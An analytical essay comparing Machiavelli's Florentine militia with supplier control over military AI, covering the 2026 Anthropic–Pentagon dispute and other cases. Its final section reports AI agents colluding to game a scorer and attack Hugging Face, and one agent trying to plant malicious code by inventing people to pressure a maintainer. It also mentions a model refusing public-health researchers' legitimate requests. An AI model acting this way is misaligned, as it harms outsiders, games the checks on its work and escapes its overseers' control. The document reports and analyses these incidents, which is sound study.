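Machiavelli told the citizens that he had begun in the countryside because foot soldiers are easier to organise than cavalry, and people learn to obey more easily than they learn to command. The countrymen would start by obeying on foot, and the citizens would later command and serve on horseback. Fournel and Zancarini (2014), in *fanteria*, think he chose this argument to win over citizens who distrusted the scheme. Machiavelli promised that it would be easy to extend the militia to the city once the countryside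 was in order, but the republic fell before that happened.

Leading Florentines were afraid to arm either the city's citizens or its subjects. Armed citizens might fight one another, or help Soderini, who held his office for life, become a tyrant. Armed subjects might rebel, as Arezzo had done in 1502. Machiavelli also feared rebellion, and advised against starting the militia in the larger subject towns, because Tuscans who found they could live independently would no longer want a master, especially if they had weapons and the master had none.

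His choice of captain, Miguel de Corella, didn't reassure anyone. Don Michele, as Italians called him, was a Spaniard who had been Borgia's captain and strangler, and he had personally killed two of the rebel captains at Senigallia. Early in 1506 Florence put him in charge of policing the countryside and disciplining the new recruits. Under Borgia he had been a good example of a *creato*, the sort of dependant whom Machiavelli counted among a ruler's own arms, but to Florence he was a hired foreigner. The historian Guicciardini reports that some citizens suspected Soderini of wanting to use him in a coup. No coup took place, and Florence dismissed him in 1507. He was murdered in Milan a few months later.

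### Numbers, training and pay

The law required the Nine to keep at least 10,000 men enrolled. Every man was to have an iron breastplate, and in each hundred at least 70 were to carry lances and ten handguns. The government also had to keep at least 2,000 breastplates, 500 handguns and 4,000 lances in reserve in its palace, as Fournel and Zancarini note. Constables, who commanded the companies, drilled the men to fight in the German style, as a dense block of pikemen like the Swiss.

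The men trained on feast days and spent the rest of their time farming. Florence paid them a soldier's wage only when it called them up. The wage was about three ducats a month, roughly what a hired foot soldier earned. This arrangement kept the militia cheap in peacetime but left most of the men with little practice.

Because Florence feared a coup, it also barred constables from leading men from their own home areas and required them to move to a different company every year. These rules stopped officers from building a personal following, but as a result the men hardly knew the officers who would lead them in battle. Florence had accepted a similar loss when it kept its mercenaries on short contracts to prevent favouritism.

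The militia never replaced hired soldiers, so by Machiavelli's own classification the republic had mixed arms. According to Colish, Machiavelli himself drafted a plan for the city's new defences that gave a large role to captains from the Colonna family, and the government had him negotiate with them in Rome. Florence didn't pass a law for a militia cavalry until March 1512.

### The recovery of Pisa

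In 1508 the militia destroyed crops around Pisa, and in 1509 it helped blockade the city from three camps. Machiavelli travelled between them to deal with pay and supplies. When the government suggested that he stay somewhere safer, he replied that if he had wanted to avoid danger and effort he would not have left Florence. Pisa surrendered in June 1509, more than 14 years after it broke away.

This was a success. Unlike the lent and hired troops before them, the militiamen stayed for months and did what Machiavelli asked of them. But Pisa surrendered because it was starving. Florence had paid the kings of France and Spain large sums not to help Pisa, and a hired Genoese captain blocked the mouth of the Arno with his ships. Venice, which had once supported the Pisans, was losing a war against most of its neighbours. The militia didn't have to storm a wall or face an army in the open, so the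 campaign showed that the men would put up with discomfort and obey orders, but not how well they could fight.

### The sack of Prato

In the summer of 1512 the Holy League turned on Florence, which had sided with France, and sent Ramon de Cardona's Spanish troops to bring back the Medici. Prato was a walled town under Florentine rule, about ten miles from Florence, and Città di Prato's *The sack of Prato* describes the attack on it as only a pretext for conquering Florence itself.

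Cardona first demanded that Soderini resign, and Soderini refused. Cardona then asked for money, and Soderini refused again because he thought the enemy weaker than it was. The historian Stephen Bowd's *The Machiavellian Massacre* (University of Edinburgh) takes these details from a letter Machiavelli wrote soon afterwards. Soderini also followed military advice to keep most of his troops in Florence, which left Prato with a smaller garrison, most of it militia.

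On 29 August the Spaniards broke through part of the wall. Machiavelli says the defenders put up "slight resistance" and then all fled. The Spaniards killed people who had thrown down their weapons and knelt to surrender. According to the Florentine chronicler Bartolomeo Cerretani, they also massacred about 200 people who had locked themselves in the town's main church.

| | Lower figure | Higher figure |
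|---|---|---|
| Infantry defending Prato | About 2,000 (Guicciardini) | Up to 4,000 (later writers) |
| Infantry attacking | About 5,000 (Guicciardini) | About 8,000 (later writers) |
| Dead at Prato | More than 2,000 (Guicciardini) | More than 4,000 (Machiavelli) or 4,500 (Cerretani) |

None of these figures looks like a careful count, and Guicciardini was in Spain as Florence's ambassador at the time. If the garrison was as small as he thought, the higher death tolls must include many townspeople.

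Cardinal Giovanni de' Medici wrote to the pope that the cruelty had displeased him but would serve "as an example and a terror to others". It did frighten Florence, and Soderini fled two days later. The Medici returned in September and within three weeks abolished the Great Council and the militia, although they later set up a modified militia.

The new government dismissed Machiavelli in November. In February 1513 it imprisoned and tortured him over a plot against the Medici in which he probably had no part. He got out in March, in an amnesty celebrating Giovanni's election as Pope Leo X, and went to live on his farm outside the city. He started *The Prince* there that year, so he had recently seen Florence's militia fail when he urged rulers to rely on their own arms.

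### Why the militia collapsed

Machiavelli mostly blamed the politicians for the defeat at Prato. In his letter he accuses the garrison of "cowardice" but dwells more on Soderini's mistakes, and in the *Discourses* he blames the Florentines' pride in rejecting a settlement with Spain. He was not a neutral witness, because he had recruited the soldiers and had a reason to draw attention away from them. Bowd also suggests in the University of Edinburgh article that Giuliano de' Medici may have arranged for Machiavelli to write the letter, which would have given him a reason to make the old government look foolish. His criticism is still fair, because Florence could have tried to buy off an army that was short of food. Soderini's refusal led to the battle, but it doesn't explain why the garrison lost so quickly.

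The defenders were outnumbered five to two by Guicciardini's figures, though not hopelessly, and they had a wall to fight from. More militiamen were waiting in Florence, but nobody can say whether they would have held their ground any longer than the men who ran.

The Spanish infantry was among the best in Europe. At Ravenna, four months before Prato, Spanish foot soldiers with swords and small shields had got underneath the pikes of the German infantry on the French side. Machiavelli thought they would have destroyed the Germans if the French cavalry hadn't rescued them. Florence had trained its militia to fight like those Germans. In a description of Germany, Machiavelli also wrote that German infantry was excellent in the field, useless for capturing a town and not much good at defending one. Fournel and Zancarini quote both passages without connecting them to Prato, but together the passages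 suggest that the militia had trained too little and for the wrong kind of fighting.

Professional soldiers lost towns too. In *The Art of War* Fabrizio lists Tortona, Capua, Brescia and Ravenna among the places sacked since 1494. The real Fabrizio Colonna had helped command the defence of Capua in 1501, when the French took it. Bowd notes that Prato is missing from the list and suggests that Machiavelli may have been tactful, since he published the book under the Medici. The omission also spared him from discussing his own militia's defeat there.

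Even so, the Spaniards were beatable. They had just lost at Ravenna, they were hungry, and they had very few siege guns. A steadier garrison might have held out until the Spaniards had to leave in search of food.

The idea of the militia may itself have been at fault, because Florence asked men with no say in its government to die for it. Their pay was no more likely than a mercenary's to persuade them, and although they had homes in Tuscany to protect, they had no obvious reason to prefer Soderini to the Medici.

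Florence later partly tested the idea that citizens fight harder for a republic than its subjects do. After throwing out the Medici again in 1527, the republic armed its own citizens as well as men from the countryside, and the city held out for about ten months against a large imperial army in 1529 and 1530. Its hired commander, Malatesta Baglioni, then turned against the government and forced it to surrender, as Machiavelli had warned hired captains would. The long defence is consistent with the idea, but the comparison with Prato is rough because Florence was much easier to defend and mercenaries did a good deal of the fighting.

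Fabrizio defends the militia in *The Art of War* by arguing that one defeat does not prove it useless. An army that has lost can still win, he says, if somebody finds the fault and corrects it. The argument is reasonable, but Machiavelli never made the same allowance for hired captains.

Poor training was probably the main cause of the collapse, and much of the poor training was due to politics. Because leading citizens feared a coup, Florence kept its own citizens out of the ranks and moved the constables every year. A government that trusted its soldiers more could have trained them better, but at a greater risk of a coup.

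### What loyal but weaker soldiers cost

The militia stayed loyal for all six years. It never changed sides or tried to seize Florence, and none of its officers became a tyrant. The citizens who had feared a coup or a rebellion were wrong, at least over that short period. But the militia was not good enough to protect Florence. Machiavelli wrote that a wise prince would rather lose with his own men than win with someone else's, and Florence did lose largely with its own men. After the defeat, the republican government fell, and thousands of people in Prato were killed.

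Having its own troops may also have made Florence overconfident. Soderini refused to pay Cardona partly because he thought the Spaniards were weak, and the thousands of armed men around him probably encouraged him. The militia's success at Pisa probably did too, since it had fought no other major campaign.

A new army takes years to improve, and in the meantime the state may be less safe than if it had kept hiring mercenaries. A state that gives up a company's best AI model for a weaker one of its own would take a similar risk. Florence reduced the risk by keeping its hired captains while the militia learned, but then left Prato's defence mostly to the militia.

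## What control a supplier keeps over military AI after delivery

Whether a company's military AI resembles a mercenary or auxiliary force depends on what the supplier can still do after delivery. If the supplier can take the AI away during a war, it is like a mercenary force, such as those Florence hired, whose men left when their captains did. If the supplier, or the government behind it, can direct what the AI does, it is like an auxiliary force, such as the army Louis XII lent Florence under a commander who remained his officer. If the supplier can do neither, the client state has simply bought equipment.

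A supplier might keep four powers over a system that forces already rely on: to cut off access; to change the model, so that the same request gets a different answer; to refuse a whole class of use, such as mass surveillance; and to direct a particular operation, by approving it, forbidding it or steering the model during it. A company can have one of these powers without the others, but the Pentagon treated all four as one in its 2026 complaints about Anthropic. That dispute is the best evidence available, because it went to court and both sides had to explain what Anthropic could do.

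### A contract with two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other companies' platforms, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. A Pentagon agency vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance. The $200 million contract of July 2025 was to run for two years.

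Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its public one. By January 2026 the military policy allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but it had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Lin found no sign that the Pentagon had seen these limits as a security risk before 2026.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for office work. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Amodei and Emil Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses from December until early March, and Amodei offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

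Michael later told the court that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time if it wanted an exception to one of the two limits. He described this as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say in operations beyond the usage policy.

Anthropic may have meant its offer to grant exceptions by telephone as flexibility, but if Michael remembers it correctly, he had reason to dislike it. A fixed ban keeps the supplier out of an operation because everyone knows beforehand what is prohibited. Under the offer, an officer under attack would have had to persuade a company executive to grant an exception, which is much closer to the position of a prince who has to ask another ruler's general for help.

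### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable. But he said his many other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were inconsistent, since the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to keep and the second that the department couldn't do without it.

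Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that Anthropic had "never raised objections to particular military operations". The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later Hegseth barred the military's contractors from doing any business with the company. He also announced that Anthropic would continue serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

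Michael set out the official reasons in a four-page memo on 2 March, the next working day. In it, he alleged, contrary to Amodei's statement, that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during active military operations. Michael later explained that an unnamed Anthropic executive had made a comment to a software vendor. The record before Lin doesn't show whether the executive was worried about the law, morality or Claude's ability to do the job. Michael named no step the company took to stop the operation, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic had no objection.

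A federal appeals court in Washington later took a view closer to Michael's. The law firm Steptoe's summary, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), reports that the court relied on evidence that Anthropic had said a potential operation would violate its terms. If so, Amodei's statement was too sweeping. But neither court seems to have had evidence that the company stopped, delayed or altered an operation.

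Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and said "I think we are very close here", but they never reached a deal.

### What Anthropic could do to Claude Gov

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". In a declaration on 17 March, he said it was reasonably likely that the company's leaders would do this. His declaration a week later discussed only the risk from updates, and the government eventually told the court that real-time access was not its "true concern".

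Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector, said that the company's role on Pentagon networks ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. After that, he said, Anthropic can't access the model, alter it or shut it down, and it can't see what users ask. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new version before it is approved. Claude Gov contains a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything.

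Ramasamy had a motive to play down his company's power. But the government had access to the networks and could have contradicted him, and it didn't. His account is therefore fairly good evidence about Claude Gov, though it doesn't apply to a model that a supplier hosts itself.

On this evidence, Anthropic could not cut off a model after delivery or steer it during a battle. Francesco Sforza could take his soldiers out of Milan's service or give them new orders, and he would have been much less dangerous to the city without those powers.

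Anthropic couldn't enforce its usage policy either. The two limits were promises in a contract, and the company couldn't directly see whether the Pentagon kept them. The ban on autonomous weapons could still have mattered, because officials and contractors usually try to obey contracts, but it was a much weaker restraint than Hegseth's word "veto" suggests.

After delivery, Anthropic had power only over the next version of its model. Government lawyers argued that the company could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance" to suit its own moral views. Lin replied that many software vendors could do something similar and that nothing suggested Anthropic would.

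The government's fear has some basis. The Pentagon tests models by giving them requests that resemble real work, which would easily catch a model that had become generally uncooperative but could miss one that misbehaved only in a rare situation the testers hadn't thought of. Any developer could supply such a model, including those that replaced Anthropic, so the Pentagon still has to trust its supplier after switching.

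A model can also refuse requests without anyone at the company intending it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic worked with the government to fix this, and nothing in Lin's record suggests malice. The Pentagon used a different version, but the incident is the best example in the case of the failure Michael feared, a refusal in the middle of important work.

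### Two courts and two kinds of risk

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts.

| | California | Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
| What the law requires, according to the court | A risk of sabotage or subversion by an adversary | A reasonable finding of risk, with or without bad intent |
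| Final ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon, 25 September 2026, by two votes to one |

Lin suspended the government's measures in March and ruled against them in August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violated the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She thought that the law she was applying covered covert sabotage, not open insistence on contract terms. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to forbid contractors from doing any business with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) described a government appeal as likely.

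The Washington court was more deferential from the start. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it declined in April to suspend the other designation, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's AI supply during a war. By September the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment. The court found it enough that the company trained the model and could in theory issue updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). It also accepted that people might die if a model refused to cooperate in combat. The majority didn't dispute that Anthropic had no bad motive, but held that this law doesn't require one. The dissenting judge thought it did,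 Steptoe reports.

The two laws, as the courts read them, cover different parts of Machiavelli's complaint about hired soldiers. The California law is about treachery, which he feared from an able captain. The Washington court's concern is closer to his worry about troops who might fail to fight, whether or not they were disloyal. An army can reasonably refuse to depend on an unreliable tool, even one made by honest people. But the court's reasoning seems to apply to nearly any AI company, because they all train their own models, release new versions and have models that sometimes refuse requests.

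On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers will hesitate to build safeguards if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" can lead to a ban (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

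On 18 November the government urged the D.C. Circuit to deny Anthropic a rehearing, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek (2026), *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, and a rehearing wouldn't guarantee Anthropic a win.

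### How hard it was to replace Claude

Some civilian agencies dropped Claude almost at once. The government's personnel office blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. An Anthropic partner switched to a competing model to keep serving the Food and Drug Administration.

The armed forces took much longer. A Pentagon memo of 5 March allowed 180 days, until about 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products from all systems. The Pentagon missed that target, since Michael estimated in September that about 90 per cent of the classified work had been moved. In the meantime it used Claude to support operations in the Iran war, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

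The delay probably had more to do with integration and testing than with the model itself. Contractors had built Claude into their own products, and their trade associations told Lin that members were having to re-engineer what they sold to the government. Any replacement would presumably also have had to pass security tests and evaluations like those Claude had passed.

The Pentagon found replacements through the agreements for classified networks that it announced in May. Early coverage listed seven companies. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, lists eight, including xAI and Google, probably because Oracle joined slightly later. The briefing names xAI where other reports name its owner, SpaceX.

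Michael's conclusion that the Pentagon should not have been "solely reliant on one model" is hard to fault. But Anthropic didn't use that reliance to abandon the Pentagon. It offered to help with a handover, and its models remained in use after the talks failed. Machiavelli warned princes about captains who desert them, but he had less to say about a prince who dismisses his best captain and still needs his troops, which is closer to what happened here. The Pentagon ended the relationship hours before the bombing of Iran began, then found that it couldn't do without Anthropic for another six months.

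On 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, Michael was still defending the ban. He told CNBC that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for "war activities", and that Anthropic's terms forbid "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. Those terms would rule out much more than the two uses in Lin's account of the negotiations. Michael may have been describing Anthropic's ordinary terms, or how he thought the company would interpret them, but Lin found that Anthropic had agreed to drop most of its restrictions beyond those two for the Pentagon.

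The government didn't give up Anthropic's technology altogether, either. In April, news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding weaknesses in software. In May, Michael called Mythos "a separate national security moment", according to Freedom Bunker.

### Starlink and a refused attack

The Anthropic case contains no example of a supplier interrupting an operation. Starlink in Ukraine comes closer, although it provides internet access, not AI. SpaceX runs the satellites itself, so it has about as much control as the supplier of a hosted model.

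In 2022 Ukraine asked SpaceX to extend Starlink coverage to Sevastopol, in Russian-occupied Crimea, so that it could attack the Russian fleet with drone boats. Elon Musk, who knew roughly what the Ukrainians were planning, refused, though he did not switch off any existing coverage. He later explained that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war". This is the clearest case of a supplier deciding whether a client could use its system for a particular operation. Louis XII restrained Cesare Borgia in much the same way by telling him which neighbours to leave alone.

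A more serious allegation concerns the Ukrainian counter-offensive that autumn. In July 2025 Reuters, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that Musk had ordered staff to cut coverage in areas that included part of the Kherson region. Ukrainian troops reportedly lost contact with their drones and failed to surround a Russian position. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is true, a supplier withdrew a service in the middle of a battle, as Machiavelli expected of hired arms. However, SpaceX has continued to serve Ukraine in the years since.

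Neither episode shows that a company can order forces to act. Musk could prevent an attack that needed his network, but he couldn't order Ukraine's drone boats to attack something else.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

In August 2025 the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. After an inquiry, Microsoft announced in September that it had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the Israeli defence ministry. It kept its other contracts with the Israeli military, including cybersecurity work.

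Microsoft enforced a ban on a class of use by cutting off access, which Anthropic couldn't do with Claude Gov. Microsoft could do this because it operated the machines. But it apparently learned of the problem from journalists. Microsoft said that it doesn't look at the content its customers store, so its inquiry relied on its own business records. Even a supplier that hosts a system may have only a rough idea of how an army uses it.

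The Guardian also reported that the unit moved its data out of Microsoft's cloud soon after the first article appeared, weeks before Microsoft acted. A client that can leave so quickly loses a convenient service, but it keeps the information it collected and probably the ability to go on analysing it. Stored recordings are easier to move than a targeting system that contractors have built around one model, so Unit 8200's quick exit is weak evidence of how the Pentagon would manage if a supplier cut it off.

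### A supplier that stops trusting its own model

In September 2026, after one of its agents got around limits on internet access during training, OpenAI said that it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. The pause had nothing to do with a customer's conduct. Inference means running a finished model, and tool use means letting the model do things such as search the internet, run code or operate other software.

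The Associated Press described the step as a pause in training. OpenAI's sentence is broader and, read literally, could include running the models for customers. It doesn't specify whether those customers included governments, so it doesn't establish that the pause interrupted military service.

If a similar pause reached an army, its officers would have a model that could still answer questions but could no longer carry out tasks with several steps. The pause would affect a hosted model at once, but it shouldn't affect a copy the supplier can't reach, like Claude Gov, unless the client agreed to stop using it. The client might well agree, because a supplier that distrusts its own model probably knows about a problem that the client should know about too.

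Machiavelli's captains left for money, ambition or fear. He didn't consider a captain who stands his men down because he is no longer sure they will obey him, as a supplier might shut down an AI system it is no longer sure it can control. An army in the middle of a war would suffer the same immediate loss whatever the reason, but a contract penalty for shutting down an unsafe system would be a poor remedy because it would encourage the supplier to keep the system running.

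### Decision sovereignty

Peng Wei and Wesley Shu wrote *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* in spring 2026 with the Anthropic dispute in mind. The paper offers a more detailed way to describe who is in charge. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's authority over six parts of a decision that AI supports. The last column below uses Lin's findings to apply this list to Claude Gov, which Wei and Shu didn't do themselves.

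| Control over | What it means | Who had it with Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which outputs may inform which actions | The Pentagon |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer gets a task | The Pentagon and its contractors |
| Version | When to replace a model or go back to an old one | The Pentagon, although only Anthropic could train a new Claude |
| Constraint | What the system refuses and which uses are off limits | Both, because Anthropic trained the model and set the usage policy |
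| Audit | Records of what the system did and why | Mostly the Pentagon, because Anthropic couldn't see the requests |
| Action | Final approval of what to do | The Pentagon |

By this measure the Pentagon was in a stronger position than its own memo suggested. The real disagreement was over constraint.

Wei and Shu argue that a supplier can influence military decisions without formal authority, through its policies, its updates and the threat of withdrawal. Less obviously, they add, the supplier can know more than the client about why the model gave or suppressed an answer, and officers and buyers can gradually adjust their expectations to whatever the main supplier's model does well.

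A supplier can keep some control over military AI after delivery without having bad intentions, and requiring a human to give final approval is not enough to prevent this. An officer may be free to choose among three targets, but if the way the supplier trained the system determined which three he saw, part of the decision was made before it reached him.

The paper presents an argument without experiments or measurements, so it doesn't show how large any of these effects are. Its warning about updates applies much better to a hosted model than to Claude Gov, because the Pentagon had to approve each new version of Claude Gov. The danger from habit is the hardest to check, because nobody would notice that officers had stopped making a request. Machiavelli described a similar habit in the French cavalry, who had grown used to fighting alongside Swiss infantry.

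Wei and Shu recommend that the state own the software around the models, so that it can replace any of them. This would have shortened the Pentagon's six months. It would do less to remove constraints on how the state uses the models, because a replacement also comes with refusals that its developer chose.

### Powers used and powers feared

| Power | Cases in which someone used it | What people feared without a known case |
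|---|---|---|
| Cutting access | Microsoft in 2025; Anthropic's shutdown of two models in June 2026, on US government orders; reportedly Starlink in 2022, which SpaceX disputes | Anthropic switching off Claude Gov in combat |
| Changing the model | New versions, which every developer issues; Anthropic's help for the disease agency | A secretly sabotaged update |
| Refusing a class of use | Anthropic's two limits; Microsoft's ban on mass surveillance | A model refusing a lawful and urgent request in battle |
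| Directing an operation | Musk's refusal of coverage for the attack on Sevastopol, though only as a veto | Anthropic approving operations by telephone, or steering a model during one |

Suppliers have cut off services and refused to allow some kinds of use, so the mercenary comparison has some support. If the company is treated as the prince who lends the troops, the auxiliary comparison has less support, because no company is known to have used its AI to direct a client's forces. The equipment comparison fits a copy like Claude Gov well between updates, but it fits a hosted system badly.

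These cases are better evidence of what suppliers are willing to do than of what they could do. A company that had secretly changed a model to favour its own views would try to keep the change out of the record. But the Pentagon had strong reason to produce an example against Anthropic, and the best it found was a refusal at a health agency and a disputed remark about an operation.

### The state's power over the supplier

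During the same dispute, the US government used more power over Anthropic than Anthropic used over the government. Within ten days it threatened to compel the company to provide its services and threatened it with criminal consequences, banned it from federal work, and tried to cut it off from every military contractor. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company to express doubts about working with it.

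These powers put Anthropic closer to Machiavelli's citizen commander, whom the law can restrain, than to a captain who can take his army elsewhere. But the government's power had limits. Lin blocked part of the punishment, and Anthropic could afford to refuse the Pentagon's terms because most of its customers were elsewhere, whereas a condottiere who lost his main employer might have been unable to feed his men by winter. Anthropic went public in November, valued at almost $2 trillion, according to Freedom Bunker.

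The US government's power over American AI companies makes their AI safer for the United States than a mercenary army, but also makes it more like an auxiliary force for an American ally. Anthropic's willingness to defy the Pentagon over the company's own terms might reassure an ally somewhat, but Anthropic obeyed the June 2026 order to cut off foreigners.

Heavy punishment may also harm the United States by making suppliers who saw what happened to Anthropic slower to give technical warnings, such as Amodei's about autonomous weapons. An army needs to hear these warnings from the people who built the model.

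## Whether AI agents act on ends of their own

The Pentagon feared that Anthropic would turn Claude against it, which assumes that Claude does what Anthropic wants. In July 2026 several hundred of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had not asked them to, and according to Fortune (2026) it did not know about the attack until a week later.

Machiavelli warned in *Of the dangers incurred by princes or republics* that lent troops may act on their own ambition rather than on orders, as the garrisons at Capua and Rhegium did. If AI agents also have ambitions of their own, a client state has to fear the model as well as the company and the government behind it.

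### The attack on Hugging Face

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they found in six days at OpenAI's offices while working for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

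OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. It meant each agent to work alone. The ExploitGym paper estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs are impossible to break into that way. Agents stuck on impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for each other in software they all used. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

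The agents organised themselves quite well. One of them handed out roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active. Others volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks, because the results might help the other agents. Once the attack on Hugging Face began, more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined in.

METR had an AI model sort the reasons that 100 agents gave in their notes during the busiest hour for joining. An agent could have several reasons.

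| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target software | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The agents had concluded from a published paper about ExploitGym that the scorer, the program that would mark their work, would read their transcripts and fail any agent that cheated. They had already worked out answers that would have passed, so they attacked a company largely to learn about this check, which OpenAI had not set up.

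The figures in the table are rough. GPT-5.6 Sol produced them, and it also supplied about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. Wijk and colleagues had no time to check its sorting carefully. They warn that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and they can't rule out that it misled them. OpenAI could also redact their report, although they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions. Still, most of the agents' joint projects before the attack were attempts to fool the scorer, which fits the motives in the table.

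### The British tests

Later that month, agents took unsanctioned actions in the UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) own tests. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs in which agents built on seven different models tried to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations on the internet.

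Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the remaining five models took none. Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. The agent invented several people to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

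AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. It had not told the agents to deceive anyone or to avoid doing so. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. In other runs the agent had everything it needed and still went outside the test, so the mistake can't be the whole explanation. AISI also can't say when, or whether, the agent treated the people it contacted as real in its working.

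### Ambition, bad instructions and trained values

Suppose an officer tells an agent to find an enemy missile battery by dawn using two approved data sources, but neither shows the battery. The agent then breaks into an ally's network to look for it there. It might have done this for any of three reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

| Explanation | What happened in the example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
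| Badly specified task | The instructions rewarded any location found by dawn and did not clearly rule out other sources | Better instructions |
| Trained value | The instructions were clear, but training had made the agent put finishing the job first | Further training |
| Ambition | The agent wanted the ally's network for a purpose of its own and would have kept it after dawn | Unclear, because the agent would have a reason to resist both |

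A trained value can also make an agent do too little. If training had made the agent averse to helping with air strikes, it might refuse to look for the battery even if the order were lawful.

Very little about the Hugging Face attack looks like ambition. One agent agreed to sacrifice its own run so that the others could learn how their work would be graded, and wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero." A mercenary captain who wanted a city would not usually ruin himself to help his comrades. The agent that had handed out so many assignments seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when the search found no connection to its task, although its transcript ends soon afterwards and it may have run out of time.

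The best evidence for ambition is the 66 agents that were interested in infrastructure or passwords. Some agents also wrote about increasing what the whole group could do. But access and passwords are useful for almost any goal, including passing a test. An agent that seizes them to pass a test will do the same damage as an ambitious one while the test lasts, but it should stop seeking them once the task is over. Nobody could observe whether these agents would have stopped. Many of the runs ended abruptly on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

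Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", apparently after the genie that grants a wish in a way the wisher never intended. This is close to a badly specified task. The term fits the British tests fairly well, since nobody had told those agents to leave outsiders alone.

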